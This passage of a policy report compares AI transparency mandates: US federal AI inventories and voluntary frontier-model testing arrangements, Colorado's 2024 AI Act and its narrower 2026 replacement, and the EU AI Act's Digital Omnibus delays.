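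Unlike the bank lending and toxic release data, the reports also had no organised users outside the government. Only federal agencies used them, and because those agencies answered to the president who had ended the reporting requirement, they could not realistically sue him to get the information back.

### Why agencies still publish their own uses of AI

Another federal disclosure duty survived the change of president. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. Congress put the duty into statute in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. Agencies listed about 700 uses in 2023 and more than 1,700 in 2024. Intelligence agencies don't publish lists, and other agencies can leave out sensitive uses.

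The White House budget office tells agencies how to compile their AI inventories. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, also required safeguards, many of them from Biden's order, for AI that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which kept the annual public inventory. It also kept several safeguards for what it calls "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, impact assessments and a way to appeal.

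However, the new memo dropped the requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, along with the option to ask for a human instead where practicable. Suppose an agency uses software to flag a benefit claim as fraudulent and then rejects it. The claimant can still appeal, but the memo doesn't require the agency to tell her that software was involved. The agency's inventory might show that it uses such software, but not whether it did so on her claim.

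A statute required the inventories, and neither a new president nor the budget office could revoke it. But the inventories also began under Trump, so keeping them didn't mean keeping a Biden policy, and they put no burden on private companies. Comparing them with Commerce's reports therefore can't show how much the statute mattered by itself. The loss of the notice requirement is somewhat better evidence, because both duties applied to the same agencies and stood in the same memo. The administration kept the inventory but dropped the individual notices, which the statute didn't require.

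The Act requires inventories for only five years, starting no later than 60 days after its enactment, so the requirement expires in early 2028 unless Congress extends it. After that, only Trump's 2020 order would require the inventories, and any president could revoke it.

### Voluntary testing since 2024

Since the revocation, the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements to learn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can legally decline to take part, so these arrangements are not transparency mandates. In one of them, made in August 2024, before Trump returned to office, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to major new models before and after release.

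These agreements outlived Biden's order. CAISI has renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, so testers can see what the model itself can do. CAISI may therefore learn more about a model's abilities from its own tests than Commerce would have from a company's written account.

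The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Those agreements also left out other frontier developers, and the 2026 agreements only partly closed that gap.

#### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining new models before release. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports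 that the White House withdrew that draft in May after Trump raised concerns about competition with Chinese models. The signed order rules out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or approval.

The order has no computing threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure one danger more directly than a count of operations does, but their secrecy makes participation hard to check. Under Biden's order, outsiders could at least estimate whether a model had passed 10^26 operations. With a secret threshold, they cannot tell whether a company that submitted nothing has declined to take part or has no covered model. Researchers had the same problem when they searched for bias audits in New York City.

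The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

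According to a Chinese business news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), officials told AI companies at a White House meeting on August 4 that the tests would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Only the companies at the meeting would see the framework's details. Five Democratic senators had written beforehand to ask what standards the government was applying.

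The same report casts doubt on how voluntary the arrangement is. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had drafted the abandoned reporting rule, used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result "soft compliance," in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The government can therefore still get information from developers, but no published rule specifies what they must provide or how much is enough.

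#### The September commitments

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models, staff with enough authority to enforce those controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the announcement included no means of enforcement and that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step toward self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

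The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

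| Arrangement | What the government receives | Can a company decline? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | No | The reporting thresholds |
| CAISI agreements | Access to models for testing | Yes | A general description of the testing |
| Order 14409 framework | Up to 30 days' early access | Formally yes | The order, but neither the framework nor its threshold |
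| Joint Commitment | No specified reports | Yes | The commitments and their deadlines |

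## Colorado's AI Act: repealed before it took effect (2024–2026)

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to put broad restrictions on how private companies use AI. Governor Jared Polis signed the law and, in May 2026, its repeal. State senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original law and its replacement. Biden's order, by contrast, ended when his opponents took office. Colorado's new law drops the duties to prevent discrimination and assess risks. It keeps a weaker version of the duty to tell people when software influences an important decision about them.

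### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents, or were a "substantial factor" in making them. These were decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped make the decision and could change the outcome.

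The law's main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of it. If a company met the law's more specific duties, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

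A developer had to:

- give deployers documentation on the system's training data, its limits and how the developer had tested it for discrimination
- publish a statement on the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination
- tell the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

A deployer had to:

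- run a risk management programme
- complete an impact assessment of each system every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification
- publish a statement on the systems it used, how it managed their risks and what information it collected
- notify people before a decision, and give reasons and a chance to appeal if the decision went against them
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

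The impact assessments would have covered a system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and what the deployer had done about those risks. The attorney general could have demanded a copy, but the law exempted the assessments from Colorado's open records act, so the public would not normally have seen them. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law, so people who received no notice could not have sued under it.

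### How the law unravelled

The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 7, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One sponsor's press release, *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), called it "the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country".

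Polis wrote to legislators that he was signing with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. He was worried about what he called a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and soon formed a working group to propose changes. The duties would not start until February 1, 2026, more than 20 months after he signed, which left plenty of time to revise the law.

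Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the law in 2025. In an August special session, the Colorado General Assembly considered SB25B-004, *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency*. As introduced, the bill would have replaced the 2024 provisions with duties to disclose information and let people correct their data. It would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when a deployer's use of a system broke the law, so a victim could have recovered the full damages from either company. Legislators kept the bill's title but removed all of these provisions, and changed only the law's starting date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

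In March 2026 the Colorado AI Policy Work Group published its proposed replacement for the act, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, describes a shift from governance requirements to notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping. According to Mondaq, the proposal also let lenders combine the new notices with those already required by federal credit law. The law that Polis signed two months later kept all these features, although legislators made several amendments before it passed.

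#### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026, before legislators had taken up the proposal, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in federal court to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The US Justice Department intervened in the case. Attorney General Phil Weiser and xAI filed a joint motion to put enforcement on hold, and the court accepted it on April 27 (date from Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

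Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the order's terms, which cover both the old law and any replacement the legislature enacted in the same session. Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues.

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced SB 26-189 four days after the order. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old duties were to take effect.

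However, the repeal in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect only on January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties therefore began, after a delay, on June 30, 2026 and apply until the end of the year. This has made little practical difference because no one has enforced them. Only Weiser could do so, and he had confirmed that he would not, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

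### The two laws compared

The new law regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of "high-risk" AI. ADMT is software that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals. Most duties apply only when an ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

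| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None in this law; existing discrimination law still applies | Removed |
| Manage risks | Deployers run a programme and review each system every year | None | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None | Removed |
| Public statements | Developers and deployers describe their systems and how they manage risks | None | Removed |
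| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None | Removed |
| Documentation for deployers | Uses, data, limits, bias testing and steps to reduce bias | Uses, categories of data, known limits and instructions | Narrowed |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent directly, with a description of the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice or nearby link is enough | Narrowed |
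| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and the types and sources of data | The decision and the software's role within 30 days; details of the data on request | Narrowed |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, on request | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | Kept, on different terms |
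| Notice of software updates | No separate duty to tell deployers | Developers tell deployers about material updates | New |
| General compliance records | Deployers keep impact assessments for three years | Developers and deployers keep compliance records for three years | New |

The 2024 law also required companies to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. SB 26-189 omits this duty, but a separate 2026 law on chatbots includes a similar one.

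Legislators removed the most expensive duties and kept the cheaper notices, as the history of older disclosure laws would suggest. The public will not get the website statements, and the attorney general will not get automatic reports of discrimination. Customers and affected people will still get some information, though usually less than the original act required.

The new law is stricter than the 2024 law in only a few respects, one of which is its definition of "meaningful human review." The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the software's output. The 2024 law required human review of an appeal where technically feasible, but did not define it in this detail. But a company can now refuse a review by arguing that it would not be commercially reasonable.

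Colorado's new law also covers more uses of software than New York City's law on hiring tools. If the hospital gave Sift's score only half the weight, it would not need an audit under New York's law. A hospital in Colorado would still have to notify applicants, because half the weight is more than a minor factor. Colorado's law exempts hospitals from most of its duties, but not when they make hiring decisions. California's new rules on automated decisions would be easier to avoid because they apply only if the software substantially replaces human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*.

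### What a rejected loan applicant would learn

Suppose Dana, who lives in Denver, applies for a car loan from a non-bank online lender with 200 employees. The lender's scoring software, made by another company, gives her a low score because a data broker attached someone else's unpaid phone bill to her file. The lender rejects her application.

Under the 2024 law, before making a decision, the lender would have had to tell Dana that it was using an AI system, what the system was for and how to find out more. After rejecting her, it would have had to give its main reasons, explain how the software contributed and how much, and identify the types and sources of the data. She would probably have learned that the problem was a record of unpaid bills and that it came from the broker. She could then have corrected the record and appealed, and a human would have reviewed her case if that was technically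 feasible.

Under the 2026 law, a clear link beside the application form can serve as the first notice. Within 30 days of the rejection, the lender must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and tell Dana about her rights and how to request more information. If she asks, the lender must give her the software's name, version and developer, along with the types and sources of the data, as far as the developer has supplied this information. She can also ask how to correct her file and have a person reconsider the application. The law does not let her demand a correction of the score itself.

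Dana might therefore learn the name of the software and the company that made it, which the 2024 law did not expressly require anyone to tell her. But she has to take an extra step to learn where the data came from, and she has less reason to do so if she doesn't already suspect a mistake.

The new Colorado law also drops the requirement to give the main reasons for a decision. This matters less to Dana than to most people, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected borrowers to those reasons. Colorado lets a lender use its federal notice to comply with the state law if the notice contains everything both laws require. A job applicant whom Sift rejects has no general federal right to an explanation, so under the new law she might learn only that software scored her and that the hospital did not choose her.

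Dana would not learn under either law whether the software rejects women or older people more often than similar applicants. But the 2024 law would have required the lender to analyse the risk of discrimination in an impact assessment, which Weiser could have demanded to see. Now the lender does not have to write one. Discriminatory lending is still illegal, but an applicant or a regulator would have to find evidence of it another way.

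The comparison could be different if the lender were a bank. The 2024 law treated a bank as fully compliant if regulators already examined it under equivalent or stricter rules on high-risk AI. A bank that could prove this would not have owed Dana any of the state's notices. The 2026 law has no such general exemption for banks, so some bank customers may receive more information than they would have under the 2024 law.

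### Why Colorado replaced the law

#### Federal pressure

Federal pressure cannot have been the original cause. Polis criticised the law in May 2024, when Biden was president, and legislators delayed it in August 2025, before President Trump issued his order against state AI laws in December 2025. The lawsuit from xAI cannot explain the new law's design either, because the working group published its replacement in March 2026, a month before xAI sued.

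The order and the lawsuit may still have hurried legislators. SB 26-189 went from introduction to final passage in 12 days, after attempts to amend the law had failed the year before. But the June 30 starting date and the end of the legislative session were also approaching, so it is hard to tell how much each pressure mattered. The repeal did not fully satisfy the federal government. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July 2026 federal proposal on state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

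#### Cost and small companies

Cost is a better explanation, but it applies less to the smallest companies than one might expect, because the 2024 law exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the public statement. A company qualified only if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended, and gave consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

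These are largely the duties that the 2026 law removed for everyone. A ten-person property manager that used tenant-screening software as sold would never have had to write an impact assessment. It benefits from the end of the duty of care and the simpler notices, but an employer with 500 staff and several AI systems benefits much more, because it would have needed a risk programme and yearly assessments. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the new law has no size threshold, so small companies and nonprofits still have to provide notices and offer human review.

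#### Vague terms

The duty of care gave companies reason to worry about vague terms. A lender could not know which risks a court would call "reasonably foreseeable" or how much testing counted as reasonable. Deleting the duty removed most of this uncertainty, but it is still unclear whether the law covers a particular tool. Legislators replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", and companies now argue over what counts as a minor factor. If vagueness had been the only problem, legislators could have defined the terms more precisely and kept the impact assessments.

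#### Industry lobbying

Davis Wright Tremaine attribute the revision partly to "extensive pushback by industry", and business groups won much of what they wanted. Davis Polk (2026) list the duty of care, impact assessments and risk programmes among the most controversial parts of the old law, and the revision removed all three. Insurers, hospitals, lenders, schools and medical device makers also obtained special provisions (Holland & Knight, 2026).

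But companies did not get everything they wanted. Under the 2026 law, a contract cannot make a deployer pay for a developer's own discrimination, or the reverse. If Northfield's contract for Sift required the hospital to cover damages caused by Northfield's discriminatory design, that clause would be void. In a discrimination suit, the court would divide responsibility according to the developer's and deployer's relative fault. This was a compromise from the joint liability in the failed 2025 bill, and may help explain why the 2026 bill passed so easily.

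#### The long wait

Opponents had 20 months to organise before the duties were due to start, and the delay to June 2026 gave them five more. Nobody was receiving notices or using impact assessments yet, so repeal took away nothing that people were used to having, which fits Patashnik's argument.

The gap before the law took effect was not an independent cause of the repeal, though. Polis signed the law on the understanding that legislators would improve it during that time, so the gap was useful to him because of the same doubts that later led to the repeal. A shorter gap would have made repeal harder, but it might also have kept the law from being enacted. Most plausibly, the law's cost and breadth created the opposition, the long gap gave opponents time, and federal action added urgency near the end.

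### The attorney general's rules and the continuing suit

SB 26-189 requires Weiser to adopt rules by January 1, 2027 on explanations after adverse decisions, correction of data and human review. His office published a draft on August 11, 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft included detailed standards for deciding when software materially influences a decision, and extended duties to companies that modify a developer's system before it reaches the deployer. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office promised a revised draft by September 23, but it did not release the draft until October 6. A public hearing followed on October 26.

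Business groups asked for more time at the hearing. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) proposed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the rules take effect at least 12 months after Weiser publishes the final version. He also objected that the draft's presumption about material influence went beyond the statute. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from technology companies and banks.

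The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, urged Weiser to strengthen the rules instead, according to EPIC. With the impact assessments gone, the rules are these consumer groups' main chance to make the remaining disclosures more useful. For example, a strict standard for describing the software's role could stop Dana's lender from sending every rejected applicant the same vague sentence.

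Weiser does not appear to have issued final rules yet. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027 whether or not he has, although Davis Polk describes the date as depending on the rules. Companies may therefore have to comply within days or weeks of seeing them. Weiser has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complained that this statement would not bind future decisions, and Weiser's final term ends in January.

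Until 2030, the law generally requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be fixed. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require two-fifths of one full-time employee. Existing staff may help, but a budget that small leaves little money to search for companies that send no notices, which was also the weakness of New York City's enforcement.

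The legislature required the department to report each year, starting in January 2028, how many cases it has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix violations. This requirement expires in 2030 along with the 60-day grace period, so there may be only two reports.

The xAI case could delay enforcement longer than the rules do. The company had until June 11, 2026 to request an injunction against the replacement law. Mills (2026) reported on October 8, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that the suit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Even if the court ruled in Colorado's favour on March 1, 2027, the attorney general could not act on violations committed through March 15. Dana could not sue under the new law over a missing notice either, because only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure duties.

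## The EU AI Act: which duties were delayed and which kept their dates (2024–2026)

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. It postponed the main disclosure duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. The duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes began on time. Colorado's legislators deleted most of their law's expensive duties, whereas the EU's institutions mostly postponed theirs.

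### What companies have to disclose

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or border control. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027 to safety parts of products, such as lifts or toys, that fall under the laws in Annex I.

Suppose Northfield sells Sift, its program for scoring job applications, to a private hospital in Lyon. Hiring is a listed area, so the high-risk duties would apply:

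- Northfield keeps technical documentation showing that Sift meets the Act's requirements, and the authorities can ask for it.
- Northfield gives the hospital instructions that cover Sift's purpose, accuracy and known risks.
- Northfield registers Sift in a public EU database.
- The hospital tells applicants that it uses Sift to help make decisions about them. It must also tell its own staff before using such a system on them, for example to decide promotions.
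- A rejected applicant can ask the hospital to explain Sift's role in the decision.

Article 50 contains a second group of duties, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk:

- The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
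- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The same goes for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to it.

The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the omnibus left their dates alone.

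### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital rules. It wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission would first have had to decide that companies had adequate support, and that publishing standards alone would not have been enough. The duties would then have started six months later for listed areas and 12 months later for products, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. If the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, for example, Northfield would have had to comply from 1 August.

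The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Parliament adopted its own later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Both wanted fixed dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Niestadt's (2026) briefing for Parliament, reports that CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, had asked for the two dates that became law.

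Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

The positions in the table come mainly from a two-page comparison in *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). The final wording comes from the signed text published by the Council of the EU (2026).

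| Duty | Original date | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, instructions and notices for high-risk systems in listed areas | 2 August 2026 | Six months after support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation and instructions for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
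| Registration of systems that providers judge exempt | 2 August 2026 | Abolish | Keep in simpler form | Keep in simpler form | Kept, with two items fewer |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | As proposed | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking by newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change | No change | 2 August 2026 |
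| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Move the duty from companies to governments | As proposed | Companies keep a weaker duty | Companies keep a weaker duty |

The omnibus postpones only three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duties to register those systems and report serious incidents, and an applicant's right to an explanation, are elsewhere in the Act, so they formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section. On the most natural reading, these provisions therefore apply to no systems until December 2027, and a rejected applicant can't yet use the Act to demand an explanation.

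### Registration of systems that providers judge exempt

A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk, even in an area the Act lists as high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk and does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task. The 2024 Act still required the provider to register the system, which would let outsiders see who had claimed the exemption.

The Commission proposed to drop this registration and require the provider only to write down its reasoning and keep the record. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* called the change a relief from a "disproportionate administrative burden", since exempt systems are by definition not very risky. But the provider itself decides whether its system fits that definition. New York City's law on hiring tools has the same weakness.

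The EU's data protection authorities, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors opposed deleting the registration requirement. Civil society groups wrote to legislators in February 2026 asking them to restore it. Even the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that broadly supported the omnibus, thought a provider's decision should not stay entirely internal. The Council and Parliament both put registration back.

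They did shorten the form. Suppose Northfield also sells a program that converts CVs into a standard layout, and considers this a narrow procedural task. Northfield must still enter its own name, the program's name and purpose, and the exemption it relies on. It no longer has to summarise why the exemption applies or list the countries where it sells the program. A journalist could count the hiring tools that claim the exemption and see which companies make them, but would have to ask Northfield for its reasons. National authorities can demand the full assessment.

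### The AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. This is a substantive duty, but it matters here because it was already in force when the Commission proposed to remove it from companies. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* described the proposal as one of the most controversial parts of the package.

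Parliament kept companies responsible, and the final text of the omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. Legislators explain in the preamble that the stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones.

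One online guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that nothing already in force was rolled back. The change to the literacy duty seems to contradict this, because a company that ran one short training session would have a better defence under the new wording than under the old. Being in force didn't fully protect the duty, but it may have helped Parliament keep part of it.

### Were missing standards the real reason?

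The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies delay mainly on the grounds that companies lacked the support they needed to comply. Harmonised standards and guidelines were late, and several governments had not yet designated the authorities that would supervise the Act or the bodies that would check certain systems before sale.

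A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for instance, but doesn't say how accurate a hiring tool must be or how to measure its accuracy. Without a standard, Northfield would have to choose its own test, build its documentation around the results and hope the authorities accepted its choice. If a later standard used a different test, Northfield might have to redo much of the work.

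The argument is good for technical documentation and fairly good for instructions, which have to report the same measurements. The Commission's original design also fits the argument, because the duties could have started early if the standards had arrived early. The European association SMEunited wanted starting dates linked to standards and official guidance. In the Commission's consultation, small and medium-sized companies asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law.

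The argument is weaker for the notices, because the hospital in Lyon doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that it uses Sift. Employers do need to know whether their tools count as high-risk, and the Commission's guidelines on that question were still a draft when the omnibus appeared in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. That would justify waiting in doubtful cases, but a program that ranks job applicants is about as clear a case as the Act contains, and employers that use one got the same 16 months.

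The fixed dates also tied the delay less closely to its justification. The Commission's proposal already had final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028, so replacing the mechanism with those dates could only delay the duties further. If the standards are ready in early 2027, companies can still wait until the end of the year. In return, everyone knows the date, and the Commission can't change it based on its own judgement of whether the standards are ready. After the May deal, the Commission still said that the timetable would help get standards in place first, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

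Other parts of the proposal had little to do with standards, since a company can fill in a registration form or train its staff in AI literacy without them. The Commission estimated that its AI amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that maximum, €222.75 million, would come from removing the literacy duty, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the later high-risk dates.

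Critics saw the omnibus as a retreat from protections that legislators had only recently agreed. BEUC argued that the package went far beyond targeted changes, and a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission not to reopen the Act at all. Critics also objected to the process. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. But the Council and Parliament soon compared two options for the most important change and chose the one the Commission had not proposed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argued that the Commission should have carried out proper impact assessments and public consultations before proposing the package.

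The critics are more right about the Commission's proposal than about the final law. Legislators restored registration, kept a literacy duty on companies and cut the grace period for marking. They also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The delay is most of what remains of the original plan, and it is the part that the official reason best supports. But the Commission and national governments were partly responsible for that reason. The Commission was in charge of the guidelines and the governments were in charge of the supervisory authorities, and both then helped write a law that excused companies because the guidelines and authorities were late.

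### How a delay can work like a repeal

The delay will be permanent for some systems. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date, unless their design later changes significantly. Legislators moved the starting date for listed areas from August 2026 to December 2027, so the exemption now also covers systems in those areas that enter the market between the two dates.

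If Northfield released a version of Sift in October 2027 with a design different enough to count as a new model, it would need none of the documentation, instructions or registration that the original Act would have required before the first sale. The omnibus also makes clear that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so one lawful sale before 2 December 2027 exempts every later copy. The exemption applies to users as well as providers, so the Lyon hospital would not owe applicants a notice under the Act in 2029 if it were still using that version.

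Northfield thus has a reason to release new products before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards. How much this matters depends on how authorities interpret "significant changes". Hiring software changes often, so a strict reading would bring most of it under the Act within a few years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a public hospital's applicants would eventually be covered.

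A delay also prolongs the period before anyone relies on the disclosures, when a mandate is most vulnerable. Until December 2027, no trade union will have read a hiring tool's instructions and no newspaper will have looked one up in the database. Colorado's legislators delayed their act once and then repealed most of it. EU legislators can likewise amend a duty again before it takes effect, and if they postpone it each time it falls due, companies will never have to comply with it, just as if it had been repealed.

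The omnibus lets the Commission narrow some duties further without another full legislative procedure. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can limit the high-risk duties for products, including those on documentation and instructions, because other EU product laws already give equivalent protection. Its decision takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by three more. The Commission may not lower the overall level of protection, but companies and consumer groups are likely to disagree about what counts as equivalent. Machinery is already outside the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

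#### Signs of another delay

The evidence for a second delay is so far indirect. Telecoms associations wanted the high-risk duties to start a full year after the standards were in place, so if the standards appear in mid-2027, companies can repeat that request. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring systems after sale, which could leave companies in listed areas only three months to use it. The Commission is also carrying out a broader "fitness check" of the EU's digital laws, which could lead to new amendments.

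In the omnibus, legislators told the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". That instruction is in the preamble, which guides interpretation but imposes no penalty if the Commission is late. The fixed dates are a firmer obstacle to another delay, because only a new regulation can move them. The first omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though the Council and Parliament agreed on the main dates from the start. On the same timetable, the Commission would have to propose another delay by about the end of March 2027. The state of the standards that spring will be a better guide to whether another delay is likely than any evidence available now.

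### Article 50 since August 2026

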